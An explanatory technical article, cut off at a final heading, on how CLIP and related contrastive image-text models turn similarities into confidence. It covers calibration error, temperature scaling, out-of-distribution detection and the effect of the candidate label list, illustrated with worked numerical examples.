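# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection in CLIP and other contrastive image-text models

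## How CLIP turns similarities into confidence

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and it is the best-known contrastive image-text model. Google's ALIGN is another. A user can turn such a model into an image classifier by writing a list of labels. The model compares the image with each label and picks the closest one. It needs no training examples for the task, and the user can change the list at any time.

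A CLIP classifier gives a probability with its label, such as 95% for "dog". A person or another program may act on that probability, for instance by sending every image below 80% to a human reviewer. But the probability can be higher than the rate at which the label is right, and it can be just as high for a photograph of something that is not on the list of labels. Researchers who study calibration measure how closely the probability matches the actual rate of correct answers. Those who work on out-of-distribution detection look for ways to detect images that no listed label describes.

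### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), a measure of caption quality built on CLIP, describes the ViT-B/32 version. In this version, the image encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and passes them through 12 transformer layers. The text encoder is a separate 12-layer transformer, and both encoders output a vector of 512 numbers. CLIP then scales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

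Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million images and captions from the web. At each step the training program takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption, N² cosines in all. It then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. The original paper gives this contrastive loss as pseudocode; *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes it out as a formula. For image number i it is

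$$\mathcal{L}_i^{I \to T} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{t}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{t}_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the embedding of image i, $\mathbf{t}_j$ is the embedding of caption j, and τ, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how much a given difference in cosine counts. The fraction is a softmax: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1. Here it is the probability that the model gives to the true caption among the N captions in the batch. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1, and it equals log N when the model spreads its probability evenly. A mirror-image term, $\mathcal{L}_i^{T \to I}$, holds the caption fixed and compares the N images. The full loss takes the mean of the two terms for each pair and then averages over the N pairs in the batch.

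This loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Adding 0.1 to every cosine multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Training therefore raises the true caption's cosine relative to those of the other captions, but does little to push it close to 1.

In practice, the cosine between an image and its caption stays far below the maximum of 1. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values between roughly 0 and 0.4, and never a negative one. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports that with ViT-B/32, between 92% and 99% of the pairs in each of four collections of real image-caption pairs had a cosine below 0.35. The paper treats this as a sign that most of the pairs are weak or ambiguous. Some surely are, but 92% of the pairs in COCO, one of the four collections, also fall below 0.35, and people wrote those captions specifically to describe the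 images.

A better explanation is the modality gap, meaning that CLIP places images in one region of the sphere and texts in another. As *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes, true pairs then have higher cosines than mismatched pairs, but their cosines are still far from 1. Researchers still dispute what causes the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews experiments in which untrained encoders already put their outputs in separate narrow cones. In other experiments it reviews, pushing the two groups together after training makes the loss worse at low temperatures. It also cites work that rules out the embeddings' starting positions as the cause.

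Whatever its origin, the gap means that a cosine of 0.3 is a normal score for a good match. *LAION-400M* (2021), a public dataset of image-text pairs, used 0.3 as the minimum for keeping a pair, a threshold chosen by inspecting examples. The scale also shifts from one model to the next. *Who's in and who's out* (2024) reports that to keep the best-matching 30% of pairs in DataComp, a later collection, its curators had to set the cutoff at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but at 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

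### From a label list to a percentage

Zero-shot classification is the training softmax with labels in place of captions. The user supplies K labels and puts each into a template such as "a photo of a {label}", because CLIP learned from captions and not from single words. The text encoder embeds the K sentences, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the probability of label k is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s \cdot \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s \cdot \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}_j))}$$

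Here s is the logit scale, the inverse of the temperature τ, and multiplying a cosine by s gives a logit. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, which makes s about 14, and let training adjust s up to a cap of 100. The released models use a value of about 100, and Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) write CLIP's logit as 100 times the cosine in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. The prediction is the label with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability.

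Suppose that the list is "dog", "wolf" and "cat", and that a photo of a dog has cosines of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 with them. These are made-up but realistic values. Subtracting 30 from every logit before exponentiating keeps the numbers small and leaves the probabilities as they were:

| Label | Cosine | Logit | exp(logit − 30) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.30 | 30 | 1.000 | 94.7% |
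| wolf | 0.27 | 27 | 0.050 | 4.7% |
| cat | 0.25 | 25 | 0.007 | 0.6% |

The logit scale turns a similarity lead of 0.03 over "wolf" into odds of about 20 to 1, so the confidence in "dog" is about 95%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number after training, would lower that confidence without changing the prediction if the number were greater than 1. The confidence also depends on the other labels, since each one adds a term to the softmax denominator.

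### Calibration

Whether 95% is the right number depends on how often CLIP is right when it gives 95%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, Y for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

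$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

CLIP's training loss gives some reason to hope that its probabilities are well calibrated. The loss is a form of negative log likelihood, which Guo and colleagues point out is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities are the true ones. But CLIP learned to estimate which caption in a large and varied batch belongs to an image. Choosing between "dog", "wolf" and "cat" involves fewer and much more similar options, so good calibration on the training task doesn't guarantee good calibration here.

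A finite test set has too few predictions at any exact confidence, such as 0.8, to check the definition of calibration directly. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images. Levine and colleagues therefore print a histogram of the bin sizes next to each diagram.

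Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

M is the number of bins, often 10; $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m; n is the total number of predictions; and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For example, 100 predictions might be split into two bins. The lower bin, for confidences up to 0.5, holds 20 predictions with an average confidence of 0.40. Of these, 10 are right, so the accuracy is 0.50 and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.10. The upper bin holds the other 80, with an average confidence of 0.90. Of these, 60 are right, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.14, or 14%.

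Across all 100 predictions, the average confidence is 0.80 and the accuracy is 0.70, a difference of 0.10. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in one bin does not cancel overconfidence in another. They do cancel within a bin, so wide bins can hide miscalibration.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that wrong predictions get lower confidence than right ones, which is necessary for using confidence to pick out mistakes. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every prediction has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether a prediction is right or wrong.

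### Images that fit no label

This calculation assumes that one of the labels is correct, because the softmax probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. If a photo of a truck gives the three-label classifier cosines of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.15, each is 0.10 lower than for the dog photo, but the differences between them are the same, so the confidence in "dog" is again 95%. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tree that CLIP labels "bird". In practice the differences rarely match exactly, and the absolute level of the cosines helps somewhat in detecting images that fit none of the labels. But when Ming and colleagues plotted the highest cosine for images that belonged to the list and images that did not, the two distributions overlapped.

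An image is in-distribution (ID) if one of the listed labels describes it, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if none does. Under the older definition, an OOD image was one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The difference seldom mattered for a conventional classifier, because its labels were the kinds of object it was trained on. CLIP, however, is pretrained on a vast range of images, and the user writes the list of labels afterwards. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines ID and OOD by the user's labels, regardless of the pretraining data.

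A photo of a rabbit is OOD for the list "dog", "wolf", "cat", even though CLIP has almost certainly trained on many rabbits. Adding "rabbit" to the list makes the same photo ID, with no change to the model. A crude sketch of a dog is ID even if CLIP trained on few drawings like it. A detector therefore has to test the image against the list, not just check whether it differs from CLIP's training data.

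To do this, a detector gives each image a score, higher for images that seem to belong, and accepts those above a threshold. Researchers mostly report two measures of how well the score works, both defined in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. If four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3, the ID image scores higher in six of the eight pairings, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

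FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass. Lower is better. It is a harsher measure than AUROC because it depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, whose scores overlap most with those of OOD images. Ming and colleagues tested their own score, maximum concept matching (MCM), with the thousand ImageNet labels as the list and four other image collections as OOD. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the average AUROC was 90.8%, but the average FPR95 was 42.7%.

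### Is the label right, and does any label apply?

Misclassification detection finds images that CLIP labels incorrectly even though the correct label is on its list, such as a wolf labeled "dog" when "wolf" is an option. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection finds images that no label on the list fits, such as a truck labeled "dog" when the list has no label for trucks. Before CLIP existed, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the largest softmax probability as the score for both tasks and evaluated it on each separately.

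The same score can do well at one job and badly at the other, as MCM does. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, used it to separate CLIP's correct ImageNet predictions from its incorrect ones, again with ViT-B/16. AUROC here is the chance that a correct prediction scores higher than an incorrect one. MCM reached 69.7%, while CLIP's ordinary confidence reached 81.0%. Across ten more specialized datasets, the averages were 72.5% and 82.2%.

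The fair comparison is between 69.7% and 81.0%, which come from the same model, images and labels. The drop from 90.8% to 69.7% is weak evidence because the two figures come from different tasks, one of which may be harder. Ming and colleagues' main results contain no equally fair comparison that favors MCM. MCM beats a softmax confidence there, by 90.8% to 82.0%, but that confidence comes from a classifier they trained on CLIP's image embeddings, not from the zero-shot probabilities that Dong and colleagues used.

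MCM is poor at finding wrong labels because it barely changes when two labels are nearly tied. Like ordinary confidence, it is the largest softmax probability over the list of labels, but it uses a logit scale of 1 instead of 100. If a photo of a husky is compared with 1,000 labels, and the cosine similarity is 0.300 with "husky", 0.299 with "malamute" and 0.200 with every other label, ordinary confidence is 51%, which fairly reflects the near-tie. If the similarity with "malamute" dropped to 0.200, ordinary confidence would rise to 96%, but MCM would rise by only about one part in ten thousand. At a logit scale of 1, the score depends almost entirely on how far the best label's similarity is above the list's average, and a single close rival barely changes that average. This matters little for deciding whether the photo shows anything on the list, because a husky that might be a malamute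 is still plainly a dog. It matters more for finding wrong labels, because many of CLIP's wrong answers come from close calls between two labels.

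## The logit scale and temperature scaling

CLIP's logit scale of 100 comes from pretraining, where it helped the model pick one caption out of a large batch. Calibrated probabilities over three labels, or over a thousand, may require a different value, and temperature scaling is the standard way to find it.

### Why the scale is so large

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) writes the trainable scale as exp(t′), where t′ can be any real number, so the scale is always positive.

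Large batches push the logit scale up. For example, in a batch of 32,000 pairs, a size that Zhai and colleagues found sufficient for this kind of training, an image might have a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the others. At a scale of 1, the true caption gets a probability of about 0.004%, barely above chance. At 14, roughly where CLIP's training began, it gets 0.05%, and at 100 it gets 99.99%. The loss is the negative log of this probability, so raising the scale lowers the loss as long as true captions usually win. Errors limit this effect, because a large scale increases the loss from a confident mistake. In CLIP the scale ended up at 100, the cap that Radford and colleagues had imposed to keep training stable, so the final value reflects that cap as well as the data.

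The same scale would also suit a list of labels in one idealized case. If training reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, exp(s · cos) would be proportional to a caption's frequency among images like the given one, divided by its overall frequency. A softmax over K labels would then give correct probabilities if the labels were equally common among the user's images and those images resembled web images with such captions.

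Real models and tasks fall short of this. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the usual training losses guarantee calibration only at their minimum and with infinite data. Overfitting, or a model that cannot represent the true probabilities, breaks the guarantee. CLIP also applies the same scale to every list of labels, however similar the labels are and however unequal their frequencies. The training loss does not correct for any of this, so the scale can be too large for one task and too small for another.

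### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, T. Choosing T takes a calibration set, meaning some images whose correct labels are known, and four steps:

1. Run the model on the calibration set and store the K logits of every image.
2. Choose a trial value of T, divide all the logits by it and apply the softmax.
3. For each image, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct label received, and average these numbers over the set.
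4. Repeat with other values of T, keep the one with the lowest average, and use it for all later images.

As a formula, with $z_{ij}$ for the logit of label j on image i, $y_i$ for the correct label and n for the number of images, the chosen temperature is

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(z_{i y_i}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_{ij}/T)}$$

Suppose that the calibration set holds 100 images, all with the logits of the earlier dog photo: 30 for "dog", 27 for "wolf" and 25 for "cat". Of these images, 84 show dogs, 12 show wolves and 4 show cats. With T = 1, the model gives "dog" a probability of about 95% for every image. Each wolf image then has a high loss of 3.05, the negative log of its 4.7% probability, and the average loss over the set is 0.615. With T = 1.55, the average falls to 0.530. With T = 3, it rises to 0.629 because the model now gives "dog" too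 low a probability on the 84 dog images. The average is lowest near T = 1.6.

Dividing the logits by T = 1.55 shrinks the lead of "dog" over "wolf" from 3 logits to 1.94, and its lead over "cat" from 5 to 3.23. Confidence in "dog" drops from about 95% to 84%, and confidence in "wolf" rises from 5% to 12%. For CLIP, this is the same as lowering the logit scale from 100 to about 65.

Temperature scaling can reduce miscalibration substantially with a single parameter because, as Minderer and colleagues observe, much of the miscalibration in neural networks is general overconfidence or underconfidence.

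### Reusing one temperature on other tasks

Collecting a labeled calibration set for every new list of classes would defeat the purpose of zero-shot classification with CLIP. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted T once per model, on ImageNet with the template "a photo of a {label}", and reused it on other datasets with other prompts. They tested nine combinations of image encoder and pretraining data. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SUN397 (scenes in 397 classes). The last column gives the ECE with a temperature fitted on labeled images from the test task itself.

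| Image encoder | Pretraining data | No scaling | T from ImageNet | T from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.65 | 2.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.17 | 2.38 | 0.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.69 | 3.06 | 1.66 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 3.88 | 2.69 | 0.80 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.67 | 2.47 | 0.88 |
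| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 26.56 | 6.18 | 3.31 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |

The borrowed temperature helped every model, cutting the error by between a quarter and four fifths. The two ResNet-50 models stand out because, without scaling, their confidence was off by more than 26 percentage points. They were trained on only about 12 and 15 million pairs, while the rest were trained on 400 million or more. In most rows, a temperature fitted to the task itself left well under half the error of the borrowed one, so the best T varies somewhat from task to task.

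The best temperature also varies between models. Levine and colleagues plotted ECE against T for two models and found that it was lowest near T = 1.55 for one and 1.35 for the other. These values changed little across datasets and prompts. Two models with the same logit scale can need different temperatures if one spreads its cosine similarities more widely.

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, tested the same idea on 35 image-text models, mostly variants of CLIP, changing one thing at a time between the calibration set and the test set. They first varied image style, fitting T on half of the ImageNet validation photos and testing on images that show ImageNet classes in other forms, such as sketches, cartoons and sculptures. The average ECE fell to about 5% for the image-text models but rose to about 15% for conventional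 classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose temperature did not transfer from photos to the other styles.

Temperatures fitted on datasets with different labels also reduced calibration error on the ImageNet sketches and renditions. These datasets were CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday classes, and the photographs in DomainNet, a 345-class collection. Temperatures fitted at a different level of a label hierarchy also reduced the error, for example when the fitting images were labeled "bag" and the test labels were specific kinds of bag, such as "backpack". Matching levels worked slightly better.

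The calibration set could also be very small. Error stopped falling after 40 to 50 randomly chosen images, even for ImageNet, where 50 images leave at least 950 of the 1,000 classes without an example. This is plausible because the method has only one parameter, and an image of any class gives some evidence about whether the model is generally overconfident.

If even 50 labeled images are unavailable, synthetic ones may be enough. Tu and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class and the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn them into pictures, one per class. They fitted T on these and tested on sketches. Across four groups of ImageNet classes, the average ECE dropped from 17% to 7%. In Living17, a group of animal classes, it dropped from 22% to 12%, which is still a large error for anyone relying on the model's confidence scores.

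### Is CLIP well calibrated or not?

Levine and colleagues conclude that CLIP is generally miscalibrated, although Minderer and colleagues had found it "well-calibrated given its accuracy". Later papers often repeat that CLIP is well calibrated. For instance, *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats CLIP's zero-shot confidence as a target that other models should match.

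Most of the disagreement comes from calling different models "CLIP". Minderer's team tested OpenAI's released models, which were trained on its private collection of 400 million pairs. Every model in Levine's table was trained on some other collection. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models, including both kinds, with 127 ImageNet classifiers. The calibration of the CLIP models depended heavily on the source and amount of their training data. Those trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than ordinary classifiers.

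The same group published figures for individual models in an extended study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024). The table shows the ECE, rounded to whole percentages, on ImageNet and six other test sets that use ImageNet labels. "After" means after temperature scaling on ImageNet. MetaCLIP and DFN are newer collections whose makers filtered or balanced the image-text pairs to improve quality.

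| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16 before | ViT-B/16 after | ViT-L/14 before | ViT-L/14 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 13 | 5 | 17 | 6 |
| LAION-2B | 13 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| DFN-2B | 12 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Fitting the scale barely changes the calibration error of OpenAI's models, so their built-in scale already suits these test sets about as well as a fitted one. The LAION models start with roughly two to three times as much error, and fitting brings them within about one percentage point of OpenAI's. Each verdict is therefore right about the models it was based on. Models trained on the filtered collections were more accurate, but not reliably better calibrated.

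Calibration also depends on the test data. Liang and colleagues measured OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on eleven datasets without any scaling. The ECE was 2.0% on ImageNet, but 8.2% on a texture dataset and 7.1% on the satellite images in EuroSAT. A paper that tests only on ImageNet will therefore make this model look better calibrated than one that includes satellite images.

Whether a model counts as well calibrated also depends on the comparison. Liang and colleagues call the model well calibrated with an average error of 4.33% over those eleven datasets, partly because the tuned models they study do much worse. Levine's ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B, had a similar average of 4.65% on three datasets, but Levine treats this as miscalibration because a fitted temperature can bring it below 1%. Minderer uses the phrase "given its accuracy" to compare a model with others that make about as many mistakes.

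Differences in how ECE was computed explain less. Levine's team used 10 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, about 400 in each for their ImageNet test set. With 400 predictions, chance typically moves a bin's accuracy by about two percentage points, which slightly inflates ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model. Binning cannot account for the gap between 5% and 13% in the table, because one team computed all the table's figures with the same procedure.

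CLIP can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the model and the task. In Levine's experiments it was overconfident and needed T above 1. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, a 2025 paper on tuning CLIP across many separate devices, also tested zero-shot CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found the lowest ECE near T = 0.5, which means that model was underconfident. T = 0.5 would raise the dog example from 95% to 99.7%. Applying Levine's T = 1.55 to that model would make its calibration worse, so a temperature should be used only with the exact model it was fitted for.

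### Models trained with a sigmoid loss

Not every contrastive image-text model learns by choosing among captions. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, treats every image-text pair in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? The probability of "yes" is a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(s\cdot\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{t})+b)\big)}$$

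Training adjusts both the scale s, which starts at 10, and an added bias b, which starts at −10. The bias is there because almost all pairs in a batch are mismatches. In a batch of 32,000 images and as many texts, one pair in 32,000 is a true match. With the starting values, a pair with a cosine of 0 gets a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is close to that rate. Without the bias, the initial probabilities would be far too high, and the first steps of training would mostly correct them.

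Sigmoid scores for a list of labels need not add up to 100%, as Sharma and Dutta (2026) point out in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, so they are not a probability distribution over those labels. Suppose that a trained model has s = 100 and b = −15, again made-up values, and that a dog photo has cosines of 0.14 with "dog", 0.11 with "wolf" and 0.09 with "cat". The sigmoid scores are 27%, 2% and 0.2%, which add up to 29%. For classification, users typically apply a softmax to SigLIP's logits, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes. The bias is the same for every label, so it cancels, and "dog" again gets 95%. SigLIP's training did not optimize that 95% as a choice among labels, even in the loose sense that CLIP's training did.

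One might expect SigLIP to be badly calibrated as a result, and *Language as a Label* (2025), a small study that classifies everyday human postures, reports that it is. A single temperature brought the confidence of two CLIP-style models closer to their accuracy but worked less well for SigLIP. The paper attributes the difference to the sigmoid loss, which scores each label independently.

Larger tests give little support to this as a general rule. On the eleven datasets of Liang and colleagues, SigLIP's unscaled ECE averaged 5.10%, against 4.33% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The gap comes entirely from the satellite images of EuroSAT, where SigLIP's ECE was 16.0%. Without EuroSAT, both models average about 4%, and SigLIP is much more accurate. But SigLIP's ECE was higher on four harder variants of ImageNet, averaging 8.0% against 5.0%. In the extended study by Tu and colleagues, temperature scaling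 reduced calibration error from 7% to 4% for a large SigLIP model, and from 6% to 5% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. Tu and colleagues nevertheless call SigLIP weak on calibration in their summary, which fits its unscaled figures better than its scaled ones. All these figures are for the original SigLIP. SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, has different weights and a different scale, so it would need to be measured separately.

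### What one temperature cannot repair

Fitting T makes the average logit of the correct label over the calibration set match the average that the model's own probabilities imply. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average. Suppose a classifier predicts "dog" for half of its images and "wolf" for the other half, always with 95% confidence. Its "dog" predictions are right 99% of the time and its "wolf" predictions 69% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 84%. A temperature that lowers every confidence to 84% brings the ECE to zero, but it leaves the model 15 points overconfident in its "wolf" predictions and 15 points underconfident in its "dog" predictions, which were only 4 points underconfident before.

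Differences this large between classes do occur. Sharma and Dutta studied CLIP, SigLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, using conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels just large enough to contain the correct one in, say, 90% of cases. They set the threshold for these sets on ImageNet photographs and applied it to sketches of the same classes. On average the sets contained the correct label about 86% of the time, not far below the target, but the rate was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes and zero for the worst class. Coverage is a different measure from ECE, but the same problem affects both because a single global setting controls the average and not the individual classes.

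The obvious remedy is to correct each class individually, but this loses most of temperature scaling's advantages for CLIP. Vector scaling, which rescales each label's logit separately, needs examples of every class and cannot be applied to a new list of labels. Tu and colleagues found that it needed about 5,000 ImageNet images to work well, while a single temperature needed 50. *LiST* (2026) adds that the extra parameters raise the risk of overfitting the calibration set.

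Class-by-class corrections may not even transfer between image styles. When Sharma and Dutta set a separate threshold for each class on photographs, the values were almost unrelated to those that sketches required, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.20. The thresholds failed mostly for classes whose sketches the model often misclassified. Its accuracy on photographs hardly predicted which classes these would be, so a user would need labeled sketches to identify them.

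The same problem arises with individual images, because a temperature gives two images with identical logits the same confidence, even if one is a clear photograph and the other is misleading. Liang and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.0% for OpenAI's ResNet-50 model on ImageNet and 21.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. If both kinds are mixed, no single T suits them, because a T low enough for the ordinary photos leaves the model far too confident about the deceptive ones.

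Temperature scaling leaves some models poorly calibrated. In the extended study by Tu and colleagues, it only reduced the ECE of ViTamin-L, a recent and very accurate CLIP-style model, from 21% to 17%.

Temperature scaling also treats images that fit no label like any other image. The truck in the earlier example had the same differences between its cosines as the dog photo, so at T = 1.55 the model's confidence in "dog" falls to the same 84% for both. Detectors for such images use a far lower logit scale, chosen for a purpose other than calibration.

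## How the list of candidate labels changes confidence

CLIP's confidence depends on the list of candidate labels as well as on the image and logit scale. Adding or removing one label can change the confidence in another by tens of percentage points.

### Ratios and probabilities

Dividing one label's softmax probability by another's cancels the denominator, which both share:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\big(s\,(\cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}_i) - \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{t}_j))\big)$$

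The ratio depends only on the two labels' own cosines. In the dog photo from the earlier example, "dog" leads "wolf" by 0.03, so it is about 20 times as probable, whatever else is on the list. The probability of a single label, however, depends on every label in the list:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(-s\,\Delta_{ij})}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the image's cosine similarity with label i minus its cosine similarity with label j. Each other label adds a positive term to the denominator, so adding a label always lowers the probability of every existing label. The table shows the dog photo with three lists of labels, assuming its cosine similarity with "husky" is 0.31.

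| List | dog | wolf | cat | husky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf, cat | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% | – |
| dog, wolf, cat, husky | 26.5% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 72.0% |
| wolf, cat | – | 88.1% | 11.9% | – |

Adding "husky" to the list cuts the confidence in "dog" from 95% to about 26%, but the photo is no less likely to show a dog, since a husky is one. Removing "dog" instead leaves only "wolf" and "cat", and "wolf" gets 88% although both labels are wrong. The 88% means only that "wolf" is about seven times as probable as "cat" if one of the two must be correct. *Beyond Retraining* (2025) reports that this also happens with real images, some of which stay close to one particular listed class because their own unlisted class is related to it in meaning.

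### Longer lists

Suppose that the best label has a cosine of 0.30 and all of its K − 1 rivals have 0.22. At a logit scale of 100, the lead of 0.08 is worth 8 logits, and the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-8}}$$

This gives the best label 99.7% confidence with 10 labels and about 75% with 1,000. To reach 95%, the best label needs a lead of about 0.05 over nine other labels with equal scores, but about 0.10 over 999.

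The labels that score closest to the top label lower its confidence the most. One label with a cosine similarity 0.01 below the top label's lowers the confidence as much as roughly 1,100 labels that are 0.08 below. A short list of dog breeds can therefore produce lower confidence than a long list of unrelated objects.

If the list has only one label, the softmax assigns that label 100% probability for any image. This is a problem when someone searches a scene for one kind of object. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026) addresses it by adding 45 generic terms, such as "object" and "texture", as competing labels. To choose them, the researchers started with 64 terms and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal most improved results on held-out scenes.

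### Synonyms and overlapping labels

If the candidate labels include two names for the same thing, they split its probability. ImageNet has separate labels for "laptop" and "notebook", which people now use interchangeably. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large OpenCLIP model classified 36% of the "laptop" training images as laptops and 45% as notebooks. For the "notebook" images, the figures were 17% and 66%.

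If a photo of a laptop has the same cosine similarity with "laptop" and "notebook computer", neither label can get more than 50%. This is well calibrated if ImageNet's annotators chose between the two names more or less at random, because each name then has a 50% chance of matching their choice, and ECE would show no error. But the split comes from having both names in the list, not from doubt about the object. A user who sends every prediction below 80% to a reviewer would therefore send clear photos of laptops.

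Adding up the synonyms' probabilities mostly solves this, but the total comes out slightly too high. If "dog" appears twice in the original three-label list, each copy gets 49%, and together they get 97% instead of 95%, because the concept now contributes two terms to the softmax. Keeping only the higher of the two cosines avoids this double counting. It also helps when synonyms get different scores, which is common. *SynCLIP* (2026) reports that replacing category names with synonyms lowered the average precision of two earlier object detectors on new classes by 8.8 and 9.5 points. A model trained to treat synonyms alike still lost 4.4 points.

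Some labels are special cases of others. Kisel and colleagues point out that ImageNet lists "tusker" alongside the African and Indian elephants, and "tub" alongside "bathtub". Both labels can be true of one image, but the softmax treats them as mutually exclusive. In the husky example, the reported confidence is 72%, but the probabilities for "dog" and "husky" add up to 98.5%, which is the better estimate of the probability that the photo shows a dog.

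Listing only broad labels would avoid the overlap, but CLIP recognizes broad categories less well than specific ones. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added 820 broader labels to ImageNet from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning. For a label such as "feline", they scored each image either by its cosine with "feline" or by its highest cosine with any of the specific animals under that heading. They measured mean average precision, which is high when images that fit a label rank above those that don't. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, mean average precision was 34% using the broad names and 72% using the specific ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to web captions, whose writers tend to use fairly specific words. Listing a broad category's members and combining their scores will therefore often work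 better than using the category's name.

### Why one temperature can still suit many lists

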